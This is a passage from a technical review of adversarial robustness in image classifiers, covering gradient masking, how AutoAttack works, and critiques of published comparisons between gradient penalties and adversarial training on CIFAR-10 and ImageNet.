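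The combination caused this, rather than label smoothing alone. With multi-step adversarial training and δ = 0.5, the same change of attack lowered CIFAR-10 robust accuracy only from 47.5% to 44.7%. Smoothed labels can also give stronger gradients, although Naseer and colleagues argue that they always give weaker ones. If the correct class has a probability of 0.99, it is 0.01 away from a target of 1 but 0.74 away from a target of 0.25. This masking also differs from the saturation described above. With ten classes and δ = 0.75, a network that fits its targets gives the correct class a probability of only 0.25 and each of the others 0.083, a logit difference of 1.1. High confidence is therefore a useful warning sign of masking, but low confidence doesn't rule it out.

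Training with no connection to robustness can have the same effect. Boenisch and colleagues trained MNIST networks with differential privacy, which clips the weight gradients of individual examples and adds noise to them. For one architecture, strong noise with a high clipping limit made PGD's success rate level off below 100% after about ten steps. This plateau didn't appear in their other architecture.

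### Measuring the degree of masking

These cases range from a few missed images to complete failure of the attack, so a yes-or-no verdict loses information. Gomes tested five measures meant to show how strongly a network masks its gradients. He compared them with the drop in accuracy from FGSM to stronger attacks, and judged two of them the best:

- FGSM–PGD cosine similarity is the average cosine of the angle between the change FGSM makes to an image and the change ten steps of PGD make. It is near 1 if the gradient at the image already points where the longer attack ends up.
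- PGD collinearity is the average cosine between the total changes after consecutive PGD steps. It is low if the attack keeps having to correct its course.

The table gives some of his CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. Feature Scattering is a published form of adversarial training that uses label smoothing.

| Training | FGSM | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
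| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Feature Scattering | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 18.5% | 10.0% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Curvature penalty | 40.5% | 33.5% | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The Jacobian and curvature penalties score about as well as PGD training, and Feature Scattering scores between the robust networks and the fully masked one. The measures need much less computation than AutoAttack. But the ordinary network scores as low as the network trained with FGSM, so a low score can't distinguish a masked defence from no defence. The scores also vary with the architecture, and each one needs a robust network as a reference. The paper is an unpolished draft, and its accuracies are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that it used only about 200 test images.

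The average gradient norm, another of the five measures, would be misleading for explicit penalties. Gomes expected masking to make gradients larger, and it did in his FGSM-trained networks, where the norm was 0.74 for training at 16/255, compared with 0.02 for PGD training at 8/255. A saturated network has a norm close to zero, so it would get an excellent score.

The two preferred measures have a related weakness, because they judge FGSM against PGD. They detect a gradient that misleads FGSM's single step but not one that also misleads PGD, which overestimated SOAR's robustness by nearly 38 points. Detecting that kind of masking requires an attack that succeeds where PGD fails.

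## Attacks strong enough to compare the two methods

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper estimate of the true value, and gradient masking can inflate it more for one network than for another, even if we run the same attack with the same settings on both. The errors are reliably small only if the attack is close to the best possible one on each network.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran the same attacks on 49 published networks. In one extreme case, a network by Pang and colleagues kept 89.5% accuracy under an improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.8%. With a different loss, accuracy fell to 0.0% for Pang's network and 44.3% for Mądry's. An experimenter who used only cross-entropy would have rated Pang's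 network about 45 points higher, even though it was completely vulnerable to the other attack.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune. Two of the four use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make the attack fail.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range of a pixel, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

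- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since.

Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps have to raise the loss, or the attack halves its step size and returns to the best point it has found. The long first stretch explores the allowed region, and the later, shorter ones refine the best result. Each step also repeats a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies the large early steps.

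One of the APGD attacks maximises the cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits. The bracket in the numerator is the margin of the correct class over its strongest rival, so the loss is positive only if the network makes a mistake. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant c gives

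−( c·z_y − c·max zᵢ ) / ( c·z_π1 − c·z_π3 ) = DLR(x, y)

because c cancels. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if all three logits are ten times larger. The cross-entropy falls from 0.14 to 0.000000002, and its gradient almost vanishes. Saturation can therefore disable an attack on the cross-entropy without affecting one on the DLR loss. A network by Atzmon and colleagues, with 81.3% clean accuracy, kept 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy and only 41.2% with the DLR loss.

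AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss. It replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a chosen wrong class, and the third-highest logit with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. On CIFAR-10, the attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes.

In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. With cross-entropy, replacing a good fixed-step PGD with APGD lowered average robust accuracy from 54.8% to 54.0%. Replacing cross-entropy with the untargeted DLR loss lowered it further, to 48.5%.

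The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. It treats the decision boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and uses the logits' gradients to move towards it. The attack succeeds if the change it finds lies within the budget.

Square Attack, the fourth, randomly changes square regions of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. It is usually weaker than gradient-based attacks on networks with informative gradients, and the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 53.1% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10. But it lowered the accuracy of a network by Xiao and colleagues from 79.3% to 20.4%, while FAB didn't lower it at all.

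AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The network by Xiao and colleagues classified 32.3% of images correctly under the targeted DLR attack and 20.4% under Square Attack, but only 18.5% under all four, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

The last column of the next table shows why the combination is safer than any single attack. For each attack, it gives the gap to the best of the four on the network where that attack did worst.

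| Attack | Cause of failure that it counters | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | A badly chosen step size | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Saturation of the cross-entropy | 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | Saturation, and a search tied to one loss | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Gradients that are zero, noisy or misleading | 71 points |

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. The tested networks included some trained with the curvature penalty (CURE) and with local linearity regularisation (LLR). The following figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

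| Training | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial training with early stopping | 85.3% | 58.0% | 53.4% |
| CURE, wide network | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| CURE, smaller network | 80.4% | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 52.8% | 52.8% |

The CURE networks lost about as much accuracy under the stronger attack as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, so their order didn't change. The LLR network lost none, probably because Qin and colleagues had already attacked it with up to 180 restarts of 200 steps. It is close to the early-stopped network, with one point more clean accuracy and 0.6 points less robust accuracy. The networks differ in design, so this isn't a matched comparison, but it is good evidence that a method with an explicit penalty can withstand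 a strong attack.

### What AutoAttack leaves open

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network, so it may miss a weakness that an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, would find. *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also accepts lower robust accuracies from adaptive attacks. It excludes networks that AutoAttack may not test properly, namely those with random components, zero input gradients or an optimisation loop in the prediction.

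*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that can affect even networks without these features. An attack on the margin maximises z_max − z_y, where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_max is the highest logit among the wrong classes. Its gradient is ∇z_max − ∇z_y, and if one term is much larger than the other, the larger term can pull the attack in the wrong direction.

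Suppose an attacker can move an image up to 2 units left or right along a line. At the image, the correct class has a score of 2 and its rival has 0. The rival's score falls by 1.5 per unit to the right and rises at the same rate to the left. The correct class's score falls from 2.3 to 1.7 between 0.1 units left of the image and 0.1 units right of it, and is constant elsewhere. Moving right from the image therefore first lowers the correct score by 3 per unit and the rival's by only 1.5, so a gradient attack on the margin moves right and gets stuck with the correct class still ahead. But 2 units to the left, the rival has a score of 3 and the correct class 2.3, so the network is wrong there.

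To measure the imbalance, Ma and colleagues take the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs and group them by which term is larger. They add up the absolute margin gradients in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. Their margin decomposition attack first maximises only one term, z_max or −z_y, alternating between restarts, and then maximises the full margin.

They tested 17 defences based on adversarial training. On six of them, the new attack lowered robust accuracy over 2 points further than the best single attack they had tried before. They consider label smoothing a major cause. They also report that an ensemble version of their attack beat AutoAttack on most of the defences. AutoAttack can therefore also overestimate the robustness of adversarially trained networks. An experimenter who adapts the attack only to the penalised network may bias the comparison in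 favour of adversarial training.

AutoAttack failed much more badly on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan that needs no adversarial training. It adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions, feeds them to one network, and classifies the activations of several layers. An operation called CrossMax then combines the results by subtracting the largest scores and keeping the third-highest remaining score for each class. The original paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

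Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 images at a budget of 8/255. In the table, a plus sign marks an attack that adds to the one above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
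| + transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and a hinge loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with an adapted APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

If the last row is roughly correct, AutoAttack missed about 65% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues used only known techniques. Their most effective single change was to attack a version of the defence that replaced CrossMax with a plain average, then use the resulting images against the real defence.

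Two existing diagnostics would have indicated the problem. A plot of the loss around an image showed many sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the random choices constant. The second diagnostic, Zimmermann and colleagues' unit test, retrains the last layer so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation's attack found one for only 60% of the images. The defence's designers were somewhat reassured that its gradients produced recognisable pictures of the target class, but these pictures turned out to be poor evidence of robustness.

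Fort found an error in the first version of the attackers' own report. Each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output, so the total change could be ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

An ordinary network trained with a gradient penalty makes no random choices and doesn't use CrossMax, so it is unlikely to mislead AutoAttack for the same reasons. AutoAttack's targeted logit attack exposed the weakness of SOAR, the second-order penalty. But a penalty that produced many local peaks in the loss could weaken all three of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, leaving only Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

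### Signs of masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published five signs of gradient masking in 2018:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks with it.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget don't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

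They warned that the list might be incomplete, but many later papers treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence doesn't mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample, a defence called parametric noise injection. It adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

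Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 50.9% without noise and 60.6% with noise in the weights. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at every step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, about six points below the noiseless network's 50.9%. Its clean accuracy was almost four points higher, so the noise may simply have moved the network along its trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy.

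SOAR is a closer example for explicit penalties. PGD badly overestimated its robustness, yet SOAR didn't show the second sign of masking, because PGD still succeeded more often than the gradient-free SimBA attack. A gradient-free attack may be too weak to reveal masking. The signs are strong evidence of masking when they appear, but their absence does little to rule it out.

### An evaluation for gradient-penalised networks

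An adaptive evaluation has to try to get around both saturation and flat spots at the images, even if AutoAttack finds nothing unusual. A reasonable one would include the following:

- Attacks on the logits, using the DLR loss, the margin and each term of the margin separately. For attacks on the cross-entropy, dividing the logits by a constant first can prevent the gradient from rounding to zero.
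- More steps and random restarts, until extra ones no longer lower robust accuracy. APGD can also search at three times the budget for the first 30% of its steps and at twice the budget for the next 30%, before it returns to the real limit. This may carry the search past a flat spot. In the evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, it lowered robust accuracy by about one point.
- Adversarial examples made for an adversarially trained twin, a network with the same design and initial weights. If these fail on the penalised network, they can still serve as starting points for PGD.
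- A gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack, with enough queries for its success rate to level off.
- Larger budgets, until accuracy reaches zero.

The last test uses budgets so large that the limits on true robust accuracy are known. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic network assigns that grey image a single class, so its true robust accuracy on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 is at most 10%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero unless the network always predicts the same class. If the measured accuracy stays well above these limits, the attack is failing, and it may also be failing at 8/255.

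Both networks should face the same kinds of attack, with the same number of passes and as much tuning, although the best step size may differ between them. Adversarial images made for each network should also be tested on the other. For each network, an image then counts as robust only if it survives every attack, including those designed for the other network. The experimenter could keep doubling the effort until a doubling lowers neither network's robust accuracy by more than half a point. These steps remove the most obvious source of bias, but they don't prove that the attacks are close to optimal.

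### Three recent comparisons

In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) propose an explicit penalty on the direction of the gradient. At each of several layers, the penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the layer's features and the gradient of the loss with respect to them. They argue that changes along the features mostly rescale them and do little harm, so aligning the gradient with the features should make the network safer. Their proof is only first-order, though. If the loss still rises in other directions a little further away, the penalty has only pointed the gradient away from those directions, which is a form of gradient masking.

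The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that this happened. Lin and colleagues attacked only images that all the networks in the comparison classified correctly.

| Attack | DeepDefense | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 74.6% | 24.6% |
| APGD | 57.8% | 42.5% |
| Square Attack | 57.3% | 27.9% |
| Targeted APGD | 19.4% | 28.0% |

DeepDefense is 50 points ahead of the adversarially trained network under PGD but almost 9 points behind it under targeted APGD. Square Attack also did better than PGD against DeepDefense, which is one of the five signs. The strongest attack differed between the two networks. Another gradient attack lowered the adversarially trained network to 21.6%, so the lowest measured values are only about two points apart. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation of DeepDefense's result under targeted APGD, which was 6.9 points over five runs.

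Lin and colleagues also list an AutoAttack result of 86% to 88% for every network, including an ordinary network that had 0.0% accuracy under targeted APGD. AutoAttack contains a targeted APGD attack and counts an input as broken if any of its attacks succeeds, so these figures can't be robust accuracies under the standard AutoAttack at the same budget. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that DeepDefense is more robust than adversarial training.

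*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) compares an equivariant architecture, trained without adversarial examples, with an adversarially trained standard network on CIFAR-10. The equivariant network has ten layers, and each of its convolutions is equivariant to quarter turns, meaning that rotating the input changes the features in a predictable way. At a budget of 0.03, it had 67.1% accuracy under FGSM and 52.4% under PGD, compared with 66.1% and 54.0% for the adversarially trained network. At 0.05, its PGD accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 42.1% for the adversarially trained network.

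FGSM and PGD are the only attacks in this comparison, and both follow the gradient. PGD had similar success against the two networks, but this doesn't show that they are similarly robust. The theory doesn't show it either. It proves that the margin's gradient has the same norm at an image and at its rotated copies, but not that the norm is small. It also relies on the CLEVER score, which gradient masking can inflate. A network that kept 52% accuracy at this budget without any adversarial training would be remarkable, so the obvious next tests would be AutoAttack and examples transferred from the adversarially trained network.

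*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests. The image classifiers were trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network samples a class and receives a reward if that class is correct. With a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 250 steps of PGD was 55.8%, compared with 5.0% for ordinary supervised training. The ℓ2 budget was 7, about four times the largest ℓ2 length possible under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so a true robust accuracy of 56% would have been extraordinary.

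Other attacks removed almost all of the advantage. Under APGD with cross-entropy, accuracy was 16.7% for the reinforcement-learning network and 15.4% for the supervised network. After all the AutoAttack components, it was about 12% for both. The supervised network did better here than under PGD, so the budgets were presumably different. Adversarial examples made for the supervised network lowered the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%.

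In the other direction, adversarial examples made for the reinforcement-learning network left both networks with about 48% accuracy. If PGD had found strong examples that this network resisted, they should have lowered the supervised network's accuracy further, so PGD was producing weak examples. Zou and colleagues similarly conclude that reinforcement learning disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them.

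They also combined both kinds of training with TRADES, using FGSM examples at a budget of 3/255. After all the AutoAttack components, accuracy was 32.4% with reinforcement learning and 19.6% with supervised training, while clean accuracies were 86.3% and 87.0%. The gap is large enough that some of it may be real. However, one-step training at 3/255 is a weak form of adversarial training, and reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 epochs compared with 100 for supervised learning. The result shows an advantage over this baseline, but supporting a claim about adversarial training in general would require a comparison with a multi-step version trained at several budgets and with comparable effort.

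## The ImageNet comparison of a gradient penalty with adversarial training

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compares the input-gradient penalty with strong multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet, a much harder dataset than CIFAR-10. The experiment uses 1,000 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its main network is Swin-B, the base size of a vision transformer that divides an image into patches and lets nearby patches exchange information.

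They trained one Swin-B on images attacked with three PGD steps at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The other never saw an attacked image and had a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of its input gradient instead. Both started from an ordinary pretrained network, which shortened each run from about three weeks to one on eight GPUs. Both then trained for 100 epochs with a recipe that Liu, Dong and colleagues had published for adversarial training in 2023. The penalised loss was

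λ_CE · L + λ_GN · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where ε = 4/255, σ = 0.225 converts the budget to normalised pixel units, and the two weights were λ_CE = 0.8 and λ_GN = 1.2. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
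| Adversarial, PGD-3 at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, adversarial training is 4.5 points ahead on robust accuracy and 0.6 points behind on clean accuracy. The robust accuracies are all multiples of 0.02 points, which suggests 5,000 test images, so the difference in robust accuracy has a standard error of up to about one point. The gap at 4/255 is clear, but the gaps of 1.2 points at 2/255 and 0.4 points at 1/255 could be due to chance.

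Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the gaps at these smaller budgets might have been wider if they had also trained adversarially at a budget below 4/255. Finlay and Oberman's results on CIFAR-10 make this likely, because their network trained at 2/255 was six points more accurate under a 2/255 attack than the one trained at 8/255. The near tie at 1/255 is therefore weak evidence that the penalty is as good as adversarial training against small attacks.

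Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 1.85 seconds per batch with the penalty and 2.94 with PGD-3, so training with the penalty took 63% as long. An ordinary weight update takes one forward and one backward pass, and each PGD step adds two more, so PGD-3 training takes eight passes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five for the penalty. A more careful implementation might be faster still. In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) counts about four passes for this kind of penalty, because part of the input-gradient computation can be reused for the ordinary loss.

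### Smooth activation functions

Earlier gradient penalties had not been competitive on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the activation function. Swin transformers use GELU, a smooth function, whereas many older networks use ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

To test this, they took a pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with ReLU units, and made two copies, replacing ReLU with GELU in one and SiLU in the other. SiLU multiplies its input by the logistic function of that input, so it resembles ReLU for large inputs but bends gradually around zero. The replacement alone reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they first retrained all three versions for three epochs. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with the penalty and, separately, with PGD-3. They kept batch normalisation in evaluation mode to isolate the effect of the activation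 function. They again measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy by 24 points for the penalty and by less than two for adversarial training. With ReLU, the penalty network was 25 points less robust than the adversarially trained one and 43 points less accurate on clean images, so someone who had tried only ReLU would probably have given up on the penalty. With SiLU, it was only 2.8 points less robust and was 1.3 points more accurate on clean images.

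The kink matters because training with the penalty requires differentiating a second time, with respect to the weights. For example, a unit that receives one pixel x and outputs ReLU(2x + b) has a slope with respect to x of 2 when 2x + b is positive and 0 when it is negative. At x = 1 and b = −1.9 the unit is barely active, and lowering b by 0.2 would switch it off and reduce the slope to 0. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero on both sides of the kink, so the penalty's gradient provides no signal to lower b.

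With SiLU, the slope at the same point is 1.10 and its derivative with respect to b is about 1.0. Lowering b by 0.2 should reduce the slope by about 0.2, and the slope does fall to 0.90. Adversarial training avoids most of this difficulty because it needs only first derivatives, once for the attack and once for the weight update. Smooth activations may still help it a little. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work by Xie and colleagues, who attributed such an improvement to better gradients for generating the attacks.

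Etmann considers the jumps less serious than they seem. The penalty still changes smoothly with many of the weights, and averaging it over a batch of images smooths out the jumps, as he shows with a tiny network fitted to a sine curve. But averaging doesn't correct the derivatives that the program computes. Suppose the unit above is active on each of 1,000 images, and a small decrease in b would switch it off on 50 of them. The average slope would fall by 5%, but the computed derivative with respect to b is zero on every image, so its average is zero.

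*On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (Rowan, 2025) demonstrates this error in a simpler setting. Rowan trained a network with 50 ReLU units to solve a one-dimensional differential equation by minimising an energy that contains the squared slope of the solution. Training failed, even though the same network could represent the solution well when fitted to it directly. When training started from that fitted solution, it moved away and the energy rose. Training gave a better solution when he estimated the derivatives by slightly changing each weight and recomputing the energy, and also when he squared the ReLU to remove its kink. In this problem, at least, the failure came from the computed derivatives, not the objective.

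Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did no such test on ImageNet, so the same mechanism probably explains their ReLU result, but this has not been established. They also tried the ReLU network with only one pair of weights, 0.5 for the loss and 0.5 for the penalty. A weaker penalty might have worked better, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used ReLU networks and found gradient penalties as good as adversarial training against small attacks. Even smooth networks collapsed under a strong penalty if the optimizer did not adapt its step sizes or the learning rate was too high at the start of training.

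### How equal the comparison was

By the first-order conversion rule, the penalty on Swin-B was nominally stronger than the attack. Dividing the penalised loss by 0.8 gives

L + 1.5 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

which corresponds to a budget of 1.5 × 4/255 = 6/255, compared with 4/255 for PGD. The overall factor of 0.8 makes little difference, because the AdamW optimizer rescales its updates by the recent size of the gradients. Despite this larger nominal budget, the penalty network kept slightly more clean accuracy and was less robust. The ResNet-50 comparison is better matched in this respect, because equal weights of 0.5 give a nominal budget of exactly 4/255. There the smooth penalty networks were also slightly more accurate on clean images and slightly less robust.

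For clean accuracy, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues provide a second penalty network, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4. Its nominal budget is 9.3/255, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 is 52.48%. The paper gives its clean accuracy as 76.20% in one place and 76.28% in another. Interpolating between the two penalty networks at the adversarial network's clean accuracy of 77.20% gives

51.58 + 0.90 × (77.78 − 77.20)/(77.78 − 76.20) ≈ 51.9%

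so adversarial training leads by about 4.2 points at equal clean accuracy. Using 76.28% instead changes this by only 0.02 points.

The second network differs from the first in training length as well as penalty strength. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made it by training the first network for 30 more epochs, because starting again would have taken too much computing. Some of its extra 0.9 points of robustness may therefore come from the longer training. Even with the extra epochs, 130 epochs with the penalty take about 82% as much computing time as 100 epochs of adversarial training with PGD-3.

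These networks can't be matched on robust accuracy, because even the most robust penalty network in the study, with a weight of 1.4, was 3.6 points below adversarial training. The study trained only one adversarial network. Training more at smaller budgets, such as 2/255 and 3/255, would show how much clean accuracy adversarial training gains when it only has to be as robust as the penalty network.

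The training recipes also differed slightly. For Swin-B, the penalty run used half the learning rate, a batch size of 532 instead of 512, and a warm-up that started at a learning rate ten times higher. Different learning rates are reasonable if each method gets an equal search, but the adversarial run used the published recipe unchanged. The baseline still seems sound, because that recipe was designed for adversarial training and the resulting network performed about as well as the public Swin-B of Liu and colleagues, which has 76.86% clean and 56.16% robust accuracy. The accuracies are single figures without a spread over random seeds, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

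The ResNet-50 runs did share one recipe, but their baseline is weaker than a public ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained adversarially with ordinary ReLU units. That model has 63.99% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy, both higher than for any network in the activation experiment. The experiment is good evidence about activation functions, but it does not show how close a penalty can come to the best adversarially trained ResNet-50.

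A smaller comparison on CIFAR-10 has a more serious problem, which is its weak adversarial training baseline. With a PreActResNet-18, the penalty reached 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while adversarial training reached 69.8% and 42.1%. The penalty's eight-point lead in clean accuracy is less impressive than it looks because 69.8% is very low for adversarial training. Pan and Yao's PGD network with weight averaging had 82.4% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy, well above both methods here. The networks and training recipes differ, but the baseline is too weak to support a claim of near parity on CIFAR-10.

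### Tests for gradient masking

A method that penalises the gradient needs particularly careful attacks, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues devote an appendix to them. They ran these tests on the main penalty network, at a budget of 4/255 except where the budget itself varied:

- Doubling the number of steps from 100 to 200 in every AutoAttack component except Square Attack raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 points.
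- The larger version of AutoAttack, with an untargeted logit attack and an untargeted boundary attack added, raised it by 0.08 points.
- PGD with 100 steps left 54% accuracy, while adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network left 63.6%.
- PGD steps along the raw gradient, instead of its signs, left 65%.
- Under PGD, accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew to 32/255.

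None of these attacks was adapted to the weaknesses that a gradient penalty might create. An adaptive attack could, for example, attack each term of the margin separately or start PGD from the transferred examples. The appendix has an entry for adaptive attacks, but it lists only AutoAttack and its larger version, on the grounds that these include targeted, boundary-based and gradient-free attacks.

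Still, the results differ greatly from those of SOAR, whose robust accuracy fell from 56% under PGD to 18% under a targeted logit attack. For the Swin-B penalty network, the drop from PGD to AutoAttack was only about 2.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the drop was 7.1 points for the penalty network and 6.8 for the adversarial one, so PGD overestimated their robustness by nearly the same amount. Severe masking is therefore unlikely. If some masking remains in the penalty network, adversarial training's true lead is larger than 4.2 points, unless AutoAttack also overestimates the adversarial network's robustness.

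Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin-B with one-step FGSM attacks from random starting points. Its accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the penalty network's until about epoch 43. It then suffered catastrophic overfitting, which never happened to the penalty network. By epoch 57, the FGSM-trained network had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.8% under 100-step PGD. The similar results before the collapse fit the first-order theory, in which one FGSM step and the gradient penalty raise the loss by the same amount.

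### At the image and away from it

The penalty and adversarial networks have almost the same average slope and curvature at the images. Over 3,200 validation images, the average ℓ2 norm of the input gradient was 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. The average curvature, measured by the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, was 0.79 for the penalty network, 0.75 for the adversarial one, and about a million for the ordinary one. These curvature measurements are informative because GELU, unlike ReLU, is smooth.

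The networks therefore nearly match in gradient norm as well as in clean accuracy, although this wasn't planned. Their robust accuracies still differ by more than four points, so the average gradient norm at the images can't fully explain the difference in robustness.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved 1,000 images step by step towards the adversarial examples that five-step PGD had found for them. Very close to the original image, the penalty network had the lower loss, but further along, its loss, gradient norm and curvature all rose above those of the adversarially trained network. A test with random changes inside the budget gave a consistent result. It compared the loss at a mixture of two such changes with the same mixture of their separate losses, and the average squared discrepancy was 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ for the penalty network and 0.82 × 10⁻⁵ for the adversarially trained one. Some of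 the penalty's smoothness is therefore confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, as expected from a method that never measures the loss elsewhere.

They also tried computing the penalty at altered images. Ten more epochs of training with random noise added to the images raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 52.0%. When they fine-tuned the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty computed at attacked images, its robust accuracy was 56.5%, about the same as before fine-tuning. Random noise may have helped so little because it rarely points in the direction an attack would choose.

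### Differences and similarities in the input gradients

Averages can also hide differences between groups of images. In the adversarially trained Swin-B, misclassified clean images nearly always had large input gradients, so the gradient norms formed two separate groups. The network trained with a penalty weight of 1.4 had no such division, and many of its misclassified images had small gradients.

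The linear example gives a possible reason. In that example, a penalty weight high enough to match the attack on confidently correct images was too high for misclassified ones, and this network's nominal budget was more than twice the attack's. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The adversarial network's gradients also contained more values very close to zero, almost all in the green channel, and this pattern was weaker in the penalty network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest a link with digital cameras, whose sensors treat green differently, but they could not test it without unprocessed images. Doubling the penalty on the green channel lowered clean accuracy from 77.74% to 77.38% and robust accuracy from 51.66% to 51.38%, though both drops are small enough to be chance.

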